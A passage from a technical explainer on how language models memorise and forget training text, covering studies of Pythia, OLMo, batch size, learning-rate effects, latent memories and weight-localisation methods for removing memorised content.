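For each model, they sampled 32 recited sequences (more than five copies) and 32 recollected ones (at most five). Earlier work had found that the model, given a 32-token prompt from any of these sequences, could reproduce the next 32 tokens. Two control groups of 32 sequences each, split by the same copy threshold, contained text that the model could not extract.

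Pythia's developers did not release Adam's running averages, so researchers can't reconstruct the original updates exactly. Eichin and colleagues instead simulated one update at each of 33 saved checkpoints. They took 1,024 sequences from the end of the training data, added the sequences they were studying, and estimated the average squared gradients from 256 other sequences.

The results for Pythia-1B were:

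| Class | Alignment with its own update | Alignment with updates on other data |
|---|---|---|
| Recited | 0.3 to 0.4 | Increasingly negative |
| Recollected | About 0.25 | Near zero |
| Controls | About 0.18 | Near zero |

A sequence's alignment with its own update is below 1 largely because Adam rescales the gradient separately for each weight. Alignment is higher for memorised text, so an exposure of a given size and sensitivity lowers its loss more.

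Updates on other data began to work against memorisation of the recited sequences by step 256 of about 143,000, and this effect grew until the end of training. Recited sequences were also the most sensitive to changes in the weights. Eichin and colleagues conclude that other updates constantly overwrite recited text, so the model needs repeated exposures to restore it. Recollected text can survive with few exposures because other updates hardly affect it.

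The models learned much of the memorised text early in training, so memorisation depended largely on whether later updates erased it. By step 10,000, Pythia-1B correctly predicted more than 80% of the tokens in the memorised sequences, almost twice the share for the controls. The model then had to retain these sequences through more than 130,000 further updates.

However, other data may oppose recited text partly because that text is repeated. Once the loss on a frequently repeated sequence has stopped falling, damage from other updates must be balancing the improvement from the sequence's own exposures. A sequence that appears only once gets no such regular improvement. The duplicated control group is some evidence against this explanation, since other data did not oppose those sequences either. But "more than five copies" sets no upper limit, so the recited sequences may have had many more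 copies than the controls.

The result for recollected text also depends on how the sequences were chosen. All of them were still extractable at the end of training, so the sample probably excludes rare sequences that updates on other data strongly counteracted. The finding helps explain why some rare text survives, but doesn't show that rare text is generally safe from interference.

Eichin and colleagues also tested whether these measurements could predict which sequences would be memorised. At step 10,000, a simple classifier for Pythia-1B was right 90.6% of the time using the measurements and the loss, and 84.4% using the loss alone, a difference of just eight of the 128 sequences. The difference was larger for Pythia-6.9B, at 88.3% compared with 77.3%, so direction seems to add information that the loss doesn't provide.

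### The lower layers and a small set of weights

Updates on other data worked against recited text mainly in layers 0 to 3 of Pythia-1B. Memorised text was also most sensitive to changes in the lower layers, and most aligned with its own updates there. Weight decay, which gradually weakens anything that training doesn't renew, worked against recited text in the same layers.

When a model moves to a different kind of data, interference can be concentrated in the output weights of tokens that the new data lacks. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, studied further training on data missing many of the tokens a model had learned. Raising the probability of the tokens that do appear lowers the probability of the missing ones, so the missing tokens' output weights receive small gradients in a consistent direction. Adam rescales these gradients into full-sized steps.

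Han and colleagues reduced this effect by increasing Adam's ε for the output layer only, which prevented between 39.4% and 67.9% of the forgetting in the seven stable training set-ups. Their result doesn't contradict the one for Pythia's lower layers, because they measured a general loss of ability rather than verbatim recall, and because most tokens keep appearing in ordinary pretraining. It does show that where interference occurs depends on the new data.

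To check that they had found weights that matter for memorised text, Eichin and colleagues set some of them to zero. They ranked the weights by how much each one contributed to the drop in loss from the simulated exposures to all 64 memorised sequences. Zeroing the top 0.002% in the finished Pythia-1B made all the sequences unextractable, while the loss on control text rose by less than 0.1. The percentage excludes embeddings (the weights that represent individual tokens) and normalisation weights, and corresponds to roughly 16,000 weights. Ranking the weights with measurements from only the first 2,000 steps also worked when they zeroed ten times as many.

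This is far fewer than the roughly 20 million weights that Chang and colleagues ablated to disrupt a single passage. But Eichin and colleagues removed one set of weights for all 64 sequences together. Most of those weights were in attention layers, even though the sequences aligned with their own updates most strongly in the MLPs. Removing them may have disabled a shared way of retrieving memorised text rather than deleting the texts themselves. The extractability test is also strict, and they used only the original prompts.

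In models with up to 1 billion parameters, a single attention head had a similar effect. Zeroing head 0 in layer 0 left only six of the 64 sequences extractable. It also raised the loss on control text by about 0.25, a 28% increase in perplexity, so the head is useful for other text too. Eichin and colleagues found no such head in the models with 1.4 billion parameters or more, although they searched only the three most promising attention layers of each model.

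The formula is exact for a real AdamW step, but these measurements are approximate because they use simulated updates. The simulation's biggest omission is the running average of earlier gradients, which has 90% of the weight in each step. Over many steps, leaving it out mainly changes when a gradient takes effect, so the average directions could still be about right. The simulated updates consistently lowered the loss on the sampled sequences, which suggests the simulation is reasonable. Whether the findings apply to models outside the Pythia family is unknown.

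### Do larger models forget less?

Before these measurements, researchers studied forgetting by inserting text into training and tracking how quickly the model lost it. In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) trained language models once on a batch of held-out text, then resumed ordinary training. The share of the batch's tokens that the model predicted correctly fell quickly at first, then levelled off at a minimum. This minimum was higher in larger models, so the researchers concluded that larger models forget less. Repeating the batch raised the minimum by only about one percentage point.

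The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a larger model can predict more of a text that it has never seen. Its higher minimum might reflect better general ability rather than stronger memory. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, dealt with this by subtracting the improvement on unseen text:

memorisation = (change on the trained batch) − (change on unseen text)

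Both changes are in log-probability, measured from just before the model trains on the batch. If log-probability rises by 12 for the trained batch and by 9 for unseen text over the same period, the estimate is 3.

Memorisation measured this way was still more persistent in larger Pythia models. Lesci and colleagues detected no lasting memorisation in the smallest model (70 million parameters). In the others, it levelled off about 25,000 steps after the exposure. Memorisation was strongest for the most recent batches. Lesci and colleagues attribute this to the falling learning rate, because large steps early in training overwrite more of what came before.

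Eichin and colleagues suggest a reason for the effect of model size. As the models got larger, other data and weight decay did less to counteract recited text, and in the largest models weight decay slightly favoured memorised text. This supports Tirumala and colleagues' conclusion about forgetting.

But Eichin and colleagues dispute another finding by Tirumala and colleagues, that larger models also memorise faster. The two studies are hard to compare on this point. Tirumala and colleagues mainly counted how many passes through a small dataset, or updates on a large one, a model needed to predict a given share of the training tokens. Eichin and colleagues followed 128 selected sequences per model.

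### Forgetting and privacy

Random strings are useful for measuring forgetting because a model can't predict them from general knowledge. *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* (2024) reports that models trained on a sequence of random strings forget the earlier ones, but forget less as they are trained on more strings.

Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, used canaries to study what forgetting means for privacy. They count an example as forgotten when an attacker can no longer do better than a chosen success rate at detecting or extracting it. They scored each canary by comparing its loss with the losses of all the other canaries they could have planted:

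score = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the planted one)

Canaries are ranked by loss, with the lowest at rank 1, and each one-point drop in a canary's score doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs. In a speech-recognition model, canaries repeated 20 times had an average score of 14.0 when Jagielski and colleagues removed them from the training data. The average fell to 5.6 within 10,000 steps, which made the canaries about 330 times harder to guess, and to about 2 after another 40,000 steps. Canaries that the model has never seen score about 1. In a small language model, canaries made of random tokens fell to this level within 10,000 steps.

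Unusual examples and those repeated more times lasted longer. In an image classifier, examples inserted just before a tenfold cut in the learning rate also lasted longer. The formula for a single update helps explain this, because the steps that could erase such an example are a tenth as large as they would otherwise have been.

A model can seem to have forgotten more than it has. The image classifier's accuracy on the inserted images stopped falling after about 20,000 steps, which would normally suggest that forgetting was complete. But when an attack flagged an image as training data, it was still right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

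The other result came from a small network trained with a fixed order of batches. An attacker who knew all the data and their order could repeat the training with and without an example and compare the results. This revealed with 97% accuracy whether the example had been used, even many epochs later. The example had therefore left a lasting trace in the weights, though other attackers couldn't distinguish that trace from the effects of random training choices. The attack is hardly a practical threat, because the attacker would already have the training data.

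### Forgotten text that comes back

A model that no longer recalls a text may still store it in hidden form, which is the main objection to equating lost recall with erasure. In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) looked for hidden text in Pythia-1B and a 7-billion-parameter model called Amber. They chose sequences that appeared only once in training and were hard to compress, which excluded simple repetitions. They gave each model a 32-token prompt and counted how many tokens they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn its answer into the true 64-token continuation.

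This edit distance rose and fell between checkpoints with no overall trend. Sequences became memorised about as often as they were forgotten, apparently without further exposure.

Duan and colleagues then took sequences whose edit distance was above 50 at step 10,000 but fell below 10 within the next 10,000 steps. They made 200 copies of the step-10,000 model, added a small amount of random noise (magnitude 0.002) to every weight, and kept the best output from any copy. This often recovered the text, even though the model had not yet begun to reproduce it without the noise. The same procedure didn't recover sequences that the model never memorised or had not yet seen. Sampling 200 random continuations from the unmodified model also failed.

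These controls make it very unlikely that the noise produced the text by chance, so the model must have already held most of the information. The hidden sequences also had a much lower loss than the controls, which gives developers a simpler way to look for them. The lower loss suggests that the model was already close to reproducing these sequences, so a small change to the weights could make it start or stop doing so. It is less clear whether noise can recover text that a model has forgotten more thoroughly.

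It is also doubtful that one exposure was enough to memorise a sequence. Huang and colleagues found that verbatim memorisation takes a non-trivial number of repetitions. Duan and colleagues excluded sequences that shared 30 or more consecutive tokens with other training text, but near-copies that differ at least once every 30 tokens would pass this filter. Two of their published examples are an automated chat-room message and a website disclaimer, which both tend to exist in many versions. Later exposures to other versions could explain why some sequences came back.

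Duan and colleagues propose that later training affects these memories like random noise. This fits the finding that other updates are nearly orthogonal to recollected text. But purely random drift would make the edit distances spread out over time, and they did not. Duan and colleagues suggest that something in training stabilises the memories, but they haven't identified a mechanism.

Experiments with fine-tuning (further training on a narrower dataset) show that updates can both hide and erase content. Palit and colleagues trained a transformer on invented biographies, then fine-tuned it only on new people. Its recall of one group of old facts collapsed, partly recovered as fine-tuning continued, and then slowly declined.

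They attribute the collapse to the similarity between all the facts' inputs, which caused the updates to shift the model's internal representations of the old facts in the same direction, towards the new answers. The differences between the old facts survived, and training reversed much of the shift once the model had learned the new facts. Subtracting the shift prevented the collapse. The slow decline came from changes specific to each fact, which accumulated and did permanent damage.

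Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, found a similar difference using an artificial grammar. They fine-tuned a transformer on text that no longer used some of the grammar's rules. The model soon stopped using those rules in its output, but could still interpret them in a prompt. It lost that ability only after orders of magnitude more steps.

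The time needed to suppress the output was inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the time needed to lose the underlying representations was inversely proportional to its square. Halving the learning rate would double the first time and quadruple the second. We would expect this if consistent updates suppress the output and random updates, which partly cancel out, slowly erode the representations. Weight decay sped up the erosion. Luo and colleagues saw the same two-stage forgetting in a model trained on two languages and fine-tuned on one.

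Neither fine-tuning study tested word-for-word recall of long passages. If memorised passages behave the same way, a model that stops reproducing one soon after the training data change probably still stores it, and erasing it would take much longer.

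## Why more frequent updates leave less verbatim recall

Since updates on other data erode memorised examples, a model's recall of a passage should depend on how many updates come between one exposure and the next. Developers can change that number without changing the data by choosing a different batch size. In 2018 and again in 2025, researchers found that models trained with smaller batches memorised repeated text less. Neither study establishes why, but other experiments on forgetting suggest that memories erode more because smaller batches put more updates between exposures. For text that appears only once or twice, smaller batches can instead increase memorisation.

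### More epochs and smaller batches

"Training for more steps" can mean going through the data more often, or updating the weights more often during each pass. These have opposite effects on memorisation. Suppose a passage occurs once in the dataset and one epoch takes 1,000 updates:

| Training run | Updates | Exposures | Updates from one exposure to the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 epochs | 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
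| 20 epochs | 20,000 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 10 epochs, half the batch size | 20,000 | 10 | 2,000 |

Doubling the epochs gives the model twice as many chances to learn the passage. Halving the batch size only adds updates on other data.

In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) tracked how a small recurrent network, an older kind of language model, memorised and partly forgot text during training. They trained it on financial news plus one canary, a sentence with a random nine-digit number. They measured memorisation with the rank-based score that Jagielski and colleagues later adopted, in which each extra point halves the number of guesses an attacker needs. The canary appeared near the start of every epoch. Its score jumped after the batch that contained it, then fluctuated and generally fell until the next epoch. Even so, the score rose from 3 after the first epoch to 8 after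 the third.

Spacing may also explain a result from Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails. Carlini and colleagues planted canaries up to 10,000 times in a training run of over a billion sequences, and the highest score was only about 10. They point out that, with so much other data, each canary came up less often than it would for a small model trained for many epochs. The comparison is loose, because the models and the canaries differed too.

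### Two comparisons of batch size

Carlini and colleagues also trained small networks with batches of 16 to 1,024 examples. Among networks of the same size, those trained with larger batches memorised the canary more, even though all reached nearly the same loss. The difference therefore can't come from how well the networks had learned the rest of the text.

Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, found the same pattern in modern transformers, apparently without knowing of the earlier result. They trained four models with about 1 billion parameters each on the same 83.56 billion tokens. Most of the text came from educational web pages, and about 2% came from public-domain books that stood in for copyrighted ones. They drew sets of 500 passages from the books, with 8,192 tokens in each passage, and repeated the passages in each set a fixed number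 of times, from 1 to 128. The four models used batches of about 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 million tokens.

The test for memorisation was Rouge-L, which finds the longest series of tokens that appears in the same order, though not necessarily side by side, in both the model's continuation and the true text. It then divides the length of that series by the length of the true text. A perfect copy scores 1 and unrelated passages score about 0.18. Rouge-L is more lenient than the test for extractability, because one wrong token barely changes the score.

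Recall rose with batch size, mainly for passages with more than 32 exposures. Scores for the smallest and largest batches differed by at most 0.15, which Xu and colleagues equate with about 90 tokens of a 500-token continuation. (0.15 of 500 is only 75, so the higher figure probably allows for the 0.18 that unrelated passages score.) Repetition had a larger effect. With the smallest batches, going from 64 to 128 exposures raised the score from 0.52 to 0.74, so halving the number of copies would reduce recall more than cutting the batch size by three-quarters.

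Larger batches also made the models worse at general tasks. ARC-Challenge is a set of multiple-choice science questions on which guessing gives about 25%.

| Tokens per batch | Updates | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 170,005 | 18.71 | 33.4% |
| 1 million | 85,002 | 18.75 | 31.0% |
| 1.5 million | 56,668 | 20.74 | 32.3% |
| 2 million | 42,501 | 22.86 | 29.5% |

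The models trained with the largest batches recited more even though they had learned less in general, so poor language ability can't explain why the small-batch models recited less. But unlike the networks in the 2018 study, these models did not reach equal losses, so they differ in more than memorisation.

The learning rate is a bigger problem for interpreting the result. The appendix lists one schedule for the 1-billion-parameter model, from 0.0003 down to 0.00003, and doesn't say whether Xu and colleagues raised it for larger batches. If they didn't, the cumulative learning rate was about four times as high with the smallest batches as with the largest. The experiment would then have varied both how often the weights changed and how far they could move.

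The paper also contradicts itself on coherence, which it measures with MAUVE, a statistical comparison of generated and human writing. According to the main text, smaller batches made the output more coherent, but according to the graph's caption, coherence improved with larger batches for passages with few repetitions. Perplexity, however, was clearly better with small batches.

Xu and colleagues offer two possible explanations but tested neither. The first is that small batches make the gradients noisier, which may keep a network from fitting individual examples too closely. The second is that making fewer updates may speed up memorisation.

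Lower recall also does not show that the small-batch models had lost the passages. In a related experiment, Xu and colleagues replaced the first 4,000 tokens of each sequence with unrelated text and repeated only the rest. An 8-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 82 on passages with one exposure and 3.6 on those with 128, but its Rouge-L score stayed at about 0.18. The model had therefore learned a great deal about the repeated passages even though it could not recite them.

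### How much of an exposure survives

Explaining the effect of batch size requires knowing how much a model learns from each exposure to a passage and how quickly it forgets what it learned. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured both in OLMo-7B, a language model whose training data and checkpoints are public. They resumed its training from three checkpoints and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. The model saw some passages ten times, once every 100 updates, and then trained for another 1,500 updates without them.

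Their test for memorisation was the log-probability of the last few words of a sentence copied from the passage. The gain from one exposure is the rise in this value from just before the exposure to its peak within the next 50 updates. The peak comes late because Adam's running average spreads each gradient over several updates. Chang and colleagues then define retainability, the share of the total gain that is left t updates after the last peak:

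R(t) = (ℓ(t) − ℓ_before) / (ℓ_peak − ℓ_before)

Here ℓ is the log-probability, and "before" means before the first exposure. If it rises from −6 to −2 and later falls to −3, R is 3/4. For two times t₁ and t₂, the measurements fit the rule

R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a log(t₂/t₁)

Chang and colleagues call this a power law, although the formula is logarithmic. The published results imply base-10 logarithms, so a is the share of the gain lost each time the number of updates grows tenfold. With a = 0.25, the model loses a quarter of the gain between update 100 and update 1,000, and another quarter by update 10,000.

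Cutting the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128 made the model learn more from each exposure but generally forget it faster. For exact repetitions, the forgetting rate, a, stayed at 0.26 at the early checkpoint but rose from 0.25 to 0.31 at the middle one and from 0.20 to 0.30 at the late one.

Extending the fitted lines to R = 0 gives the point at which the whole gain would be gone. Chang and colleagues report it in tokens. Dividing by the batch size converts it to updates:

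| Checkpoint | Batch of 2,048 sequences | Batch of 128 sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 102 billion tokens (24,000 updates) | 8.7 billion tokens (33,000 updates) |
| Middle | 105 billion tokens (25,000 updates) | 2.8 billion tokens (11,000 updates) |
| Late | 389 billion tokens (93,000 updates) | 4.2 billion tokens (16,000 updates) |

The gain disappears 12 to 93 times sooner with the small batch, measured in tokens. Most of this difference comes from the number of updates, because the small batch takes 16 times as many to get through the same text. Measured in updates, the gain lasts longer with the small batch at the early checkpoint but not as long at the other two, so something besides the number of updates also contributed there.

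One possible explanation is that Chang and colleagues reset Adam's running averages for the small-batch runs but not for the others. The figures in the table are also extrapolated a long way from 1,500 updates. The study compared only two batch sizes, and it measured probabilities rather than whether the model could produce the text.

### Forgetting follows the cumulative learning rate

An update with a high learning rate should erase more than one with a low rate. Consistent with this, OLMo in the original runs forgot repeated passages more slowly at the late checkpoint, where the learning rate was lower. When Chang and colleagues gave all three checkpoints the same constant rate, the late one no longer forgot more slowly.

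Xu, Zhang and colleagues at the search company Octen tested the idea more directly in *Octen-WebGR* (2026). They trained language models to answer a web search with two numbers that identify a page. A model has to memorise which numbers belong to which page, but the answer is much shorter than a passage of text. For each pair of a query and a page, they added up the learning rates of all the updates after an exposure. For example, 1,000 updates at 0.00001 and 500 at 0.00002 both give a cumulative learning rate of 0.01.

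The cumulative learning rate predicted forgetting better than the number of updates did. The learning rate fell steadily towards the end of one training run, so some pairs had about 5,900 updates after their only exposure in that run, but a cumulative learning rate of only about 0.30 over those updates. The model recalled these pairs as well as pairs it had seen later. Weight decay was switched off in these experiments, so it can't have caused the forgetting.

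The Octen researchers then retrained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on 32 million pages, using batches from half to four times the usual size and showing it each pair twice. When they raised the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, the models forgot at the same rate per unit of cumulative learning rate. They measured forgetting by how much training had improved the prediction of a page's first number. As the cumulative learning rate after a pair's first exposure grew from about 0.035 to 0.21, between 67% and 72% of that improvement survived, whatever the batch size. A 4-billion-parameter model gave similar results.

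Doubling both the batch size and the learning rate halves the number of updates and makes each one twice as large, so the sum over updates stays the same. A sum over training examples would double. Since forgetting didn't change, the sum over updates is the right measure, at least for this task.

The result also suggests that the updates don't weaken these memories purely at random. If they did, a few large updates should weaken them more than many small ones, as in the slower of the two kinds of forgetting that Luo and colleagues found. Forgetting in the search models was more like the faster kind.

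The models forgot because of later updates, not because other memories had used up their room. The Octen researchers compared models trained on 8 million and 32 million pages. On average, models trained on the larger set learned less about each pair's first number. But among pairs with equal amounts of training after both exposures, those models did no worse.

### The same string in every batch

If large batches increase recall because of spacing, the effect should disappear when every batch contains the example. *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* describes such a control. The study trained models on batches of 1, 4, 16 or 64 sequences. One sequence was always the same string of 1,024 random tokens, and any others were Wikipedia text that changed at every update. The study measured memorisation as the share of the string's tokens that the model predicted correctly given the true preceding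 tokens.

In this set-up, every update included the string, and all the models had seen it equally often after any given number of updates. They memorised it more slowly when more other text shared the batch. Large batches therefore weaken each exposure, and any advantage they have for memorisation has to come from having fewer updates between exposures. The result also counts against the idea that noisy gradients alone explain the effect of batch size, because the models memorised the string more slowly with batches of 64 sequences than with batches of 4, even though the larger batches have less noise.

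### A toy model of writing and erasing

A small calculation shows how a large batch can weaken each exposure and still leave a stronger memory. It is only an illustration, with an invented rate of forgetting. It assumes that an exposure writes an amount

w = η / √B

where η is the learning rate and B the batch size. The square root comes from how Adam scales updates. In a batch of B examples, one example's gradient has a weight of 1/B. But if the gradients of the other examples point in largely random directions, their average shrinks in proportion to 1/√B. Adam divides by the typical size of the average, so the example's share of the update is (1/B) ÷ (1/√B), or 1/√B. A batch four times as large therefore halves what one exposure writes.

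Suppose also that each update at a fixed learning rate erases 0.1% of the memory. After N updates, the share left is r = 0.999ᴺ. With many evenly spaced exposures, the amount left just before the next one is the sum of what remains from all the earlier ones:

wr + wr² + wr³ + … = w · r / (1 − r)

Take the 83.56 billion tokens on which Xu and colleagues trained their models, and let an exposure with a batch of 0.5 million tokens write 1 unit. With 2 million tokens, it writes 0.5. A passage with 128 exposures then recurs every 1,306 updates with the smaller batch and every 326 with the larger one. The calculation gives these amounts:

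| Exposures | Updates between exposures, 0.5M batch | Amount left, 0.5M batch | Updates between exposures, 2M batch | Amount left, 2M batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20,890 | 0.00 | 5,222 | 0.00 |
| 32 | 5,222 | 0.01 | 1,306 | 0.19 |
| 64 | 2,611 | 0.08 | 653 | 0.54 |
| 128 | 1,306 | 0.37 | 326 | 1.30 |

With 128 exposures, the large batch leaves 1.30 units and the small batch 0.37, even though each exposure in the large batch added only half as much. With 8 exposures, almost nothing is left for either batch size. The gap widens with repetition, much as it did in the real models.

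The invented rate of 0.1% is also plausible. The forgetting in the search models works out at about 0.06% per update when applied to the highest learning rate that Xu and colleagues list. This is only a rough check because the tasks differ so much.

The calculation leaves out random spacing. When developers shuffle their data, some exposures fall close together and others far apart. With completely random spacing, the average amount left before an exposure is close to w / (N × share erased per update). For 128 exposures, this gives 0.77 with the small batch and 1.53 with the large one. The large batch still leaves more, but by a factor of 2 instead of 3.5.

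Real forgetting also slows down over time, whereas the toy model erases the same share at every update. After 5,222 updates, the toy model has less than 1% of an exposure left, while the line that Chang and colleagues fitted for OLMo's middle checkpoint and large batch would leave about 17%. The toy model therefore overstates how completely rare text is forgotten.

### When the learning rate rises with the batch

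In the toy model, raising the learning rate along with the batch size strengthens each exposure but also makes each update erase more. For a passage with 128 exposures and batches of 2 million tokens, the results are:

| Learning rate, compared with the 0.5M batch | Written per exposure | Erased per update | Left before the next exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 0.5 | 0.1% | 1.30 |
| Doubled | 1 | 0.2% | 1.09 |
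| Quadrupled | 2 | 0.4% | 0.74 |

All three amounts are above the 0.37 left with the small batch, but for different reasons. At the same learning rate, the larger batch leaves more because fewer updates erase the memory. At four times the rate, 27% of what each exposure writes remains at the next one with either batch size, and the larger batch leaves more only because each exposure writes twice as much. Without information about the learning rate in the 2025 study, it is hard to say why large batches increased recall, even if the direction of the effect would be the same.

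The search models behaved as the toy model predicts when the learning rate rises in proportion to batch size. Larger batches improved recall without changing the speed of forgetting. With a batch four times as large, the 0.6-billion-parameter model ranked the right page first for 22.9% of the trained pairs, up from 20.5%. Doubling the batch size raised the 4-billion-parameter model's share from 37.9% to 43.5%.

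A comparison of two Octen runs also gives direct evidence that an exposure teaches more at a higher learning rate. The same pairs had almost the same cumulative learning rate after their exposure in both runs, but the exposure came at 79% of the peak learning rate in one run and 35% in the other. Recall of these pages improved by 6.2 percentage points in the first run and 0.3 in the second. This difference is much larger than the toy model's proportional rule would suggest.

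### Text with only a few exposures

Without the higher learning rate, larger batches reduced recall in the Octen experiments. This seems to be the opposite of the result for the book passages, but the toy model allows for both. With smaller batches, the model memorises more at each exposure but then forgets it faster. If there is little training between the exposure and the test, the stronger initial memorisation matters more.

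After a single exposure, for example, the memory starts at 1 with batches of 0.5 million tokens and at 0.5 with batches of 2 million. It remains stronger with the smaller batches for the next 462 million tokens, or 924 small-batch updates. By then both memories have shrunk to 0.40, and after that the memory is stronger with the larger batches.

The search models saw each pair only twice, and later updates erased at most about a third of the gain. A larger batch could prevent only part of that loss, and it would also weaken the effect of both exposures. In the 2025 study, the effect was clearest for passages seen more than 32 times over 83.56 billion tokens, which left much more time for forgetting.

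Small batches may therefore do little to protect a phone number or email address that appears near the end of training, and could even make it easier to recall. The falling learning rate at the end of most training runs makes this worse, because the last updates erase less. In one of Octen's runs, the final model ranked the right page first for 45.3% of the pairs it had seen during the last stage, when the rate was falling, compared with 30.0% of the pairs it had seen earlier.

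### Slower training and lost facts

Developers use large batches mainly because many processors can work on one batch at once. Small batches limit this, since each update has to wait for the one before it. Xu and colleagues trained most of their models on 60 graphics chips. Their smallest batch contained 60 sequences, so each chip processed one. More chips would have helped only if the team had also split the sequences or the model. For the largest batch, they could use 120 chips.

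The same forgetting also affects useful facts. Chang and colleagues argue that a model can't build up knowledge of a fact if the gain from one exposure has disappeared before the next. Their term for the longest gap that still allows learning is the "learnability threshold". By their estimates for the middle checkpoint, the gain from repeated text would last about 105 billion tokens with the large batch and 2.8 billion with the small one. Knowledge of a fact that recurs every 10 billion tokens would then build up only with the large batch. The real thresholds probably vary from fact to fact, and the estimates come from passages that the model saw ten times in quick succession.

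Reducing the batch size can make a model forget rare facts that a developer wants to keep, along with passages that it should not recite. Facts often recur in different words, which helps preserve them to some extent. OLMo forgot paraphrased passages somewhat more slowly than exact copies in most comparisons, but the small batch made it forget both faster.

The small-batch models in the 2025 study had better perplexity, but this doesn't show how many facts they lost, because perplexity mostly depends on how well a model predicts common words and phrases. The benchmarks don't help much either. All four models did no better than guessing on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, with scores between 23% and 25%.

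## Removing memorised content from a trained model

A developer can change the batch size only while a model is training. If the finished model recites someone's home address, the developer has to retrain it without that text or edit its weights. Unlearning methods edit the weights, and many begin by locating the memorised content.

Localisation could make unlearning more efficient and safer. If a passage depends on a few thousand weights, a developer can change only those, which takes less computation than updating all the model's billions of weights. It should also do less damage, but only if the model uses those weights for little else. Finding the weights takes time too, and a slow search can take up all the time the smaller edit saves.

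### How to measure removal

A removal has to be judged on three measures: recall of the target, general performance, and recall under altered prompts or after further training.

Removal should reduce a network's recall of the target to that of a network never trained on it, which is not always zero. A network will usually label a photograph of a frog correctly even if that photograph was not in its training data. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues therefore compare the edited network with one retrained from scratch without the unwanted photographs. If the retrained network labels 80% of them correctly, the edited one should too. They also train a second classifier to predict from the network's outputs whether a photograph was in the training data. This classifier should do no better on the edited network than on the retrained one. For a long, distinctive passage of text, the goal is close to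 zero recall, because a retrained model would almost never produce the exact words.

General performance usually means accuracy on new examples or perplexity on ordinary text. Both are averages and can hide serious damage to one ability.

The third measure shows whether the removal holds up when conditions change. Boglioni and colleagues require the effect to extend to paraphrased prompts. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) makes a similar distinction for answers, calling forgetting superficial if the model avoids only one phrasing and deep if it avoids all reasonable paraphrases. The study trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on three types of response, in six different orders, and then made it unlearn one of them. Only that response became less likely after four of the orders, but after the other two, a response with a similar meaning also became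 less likely. The same procedure can therefore remove more from one model than from another, so developers need to test each edited model.

### BalancedSubnet

Sakarvadia and colleagues compared 17 ways to reduce memorisation. Three act during training, three train the finished model further, and eleven look for neurons or weights to set to zero. They tested all 17 on small models with planted errors, and eight from the last group on Pythia.

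The methods that act during training were the slowest, adding as much as four hours. Only one of them prevented memorisation without ruining the model, and only in one of four settings. That method penalises weights that make the output very sensitive to small changes in the input.

The best localisation method was BalancedSubnet, which Sakarvadia and colleagues designed. It works on individual weights:

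1. Give every weight a random score.
2. In each layer, set the weights with the largest scores to zero. The number is fixed in advance.
3. Run the resulting model on a mixture of memorised and ordinary sequences, and compute w · L(ordinary) − (1 − w) · L(memorised), where L is the loss.
4. Adjust the scores to lower this value, restore the original weights, and repeat from step 2.

The value falls when the model gets worse at the memorised sequences and rises when it gets worse at ordinary ones. With w = 0.7, a rise of 1 in the loss on ordinary sequences cancels out a rise of 2.3 in the loss on memorised ones. A small change in a score usually doesn't change which weights are off, so the true gradient is zero. BalancedSubnet therefore computes gradients as if each score affected the output smoothly.

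The table shows results for the finished Pythia models. "Memorised" is the share of test sequences that the model still reproduced. Subnet is the same method without the term for ordinary text, and the greedy search is a version of the one Maini and colleagues used on image classifiers.

| Method | Memorised, 2.8B | Perplexity, 2.8B | Memorised, 6.9B | Perplexity, 6.9B | Time, 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
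| Unedited | 53.5% | 22.0 | 89.3% | 19.5 | – |
| BalancedSubnet | 9.1% | 23.0 | 6.5% | 22.7 | 4 minutes |
| Subnet | 9.9% | 30.1 | 3.2% | 29.4 | 7 minutes |
| Hard Concrete | 8.7% | 31.8 | 13.7% | 27.0 | 1 minute |
| Slimming | 31.9% | 23.2 | 58.0% | 20.1 | 6 seconds |
| Greedy search | 4.4% | 32.4 | 1.4% | 34.6 | 10 hours |

In the smaller model, BalancedSubnet and Subnet removed about the same amount of memorised content, but perplexity rose by 1 with BalancedSubnet, which includes a term for ordinary text, and by 8 with Subnet, which doesn't. A method evidently has to avoid weights that matter for other text as well as find those that matter for the memorised text. The greedy search also considers ordinary text, but it was so slow that Sakarvadia and colleagues could try only one setting, so its results may understate what it can do.

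BalancedSubnet was also the only one of the eleven localisation methods that could stop a small language model from repeating a fixed token after a trigger. This took 15 minutes and raised perplexity from 63.2 to 71.9.

### Resetting channels in image classifiers

Another method is to reset the chosen weights to random values and retrain them on the remaining data. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues used this to test ideas about where networks store memorised content. Choosing whole layers by position had worked poorly, so they tried the critical channels from the greedy search. They ran the search for each photograph they wanted the network to forget and combined the channels it found, which contained 16% of the network's weights.

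After the reset and retraining, the network's accuracy on the unwanted photographs was still 13.3 points higher than that of a network retrained from scratch. The greedy search stops as soon as one answer changes, so the rest of the network may still hold enough information to restore that answer during retraining. Maini and colleagues had also seen wrong labels return when they retrained single layers.

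Torkzadehmahani and colleagues then developed Deletion by Example Localization (DEL). It scores weights as the greedy search does, but rates each channel by the average of its highest-scoring weights and picks all the channels at once. It then resets and retrains these channels. With the same 16% of weights, accuracy on the unwanted photographs was only 2.9 points too high.

As a control, they replaced each method's channels with random ones, keeping the number in each layer the same:

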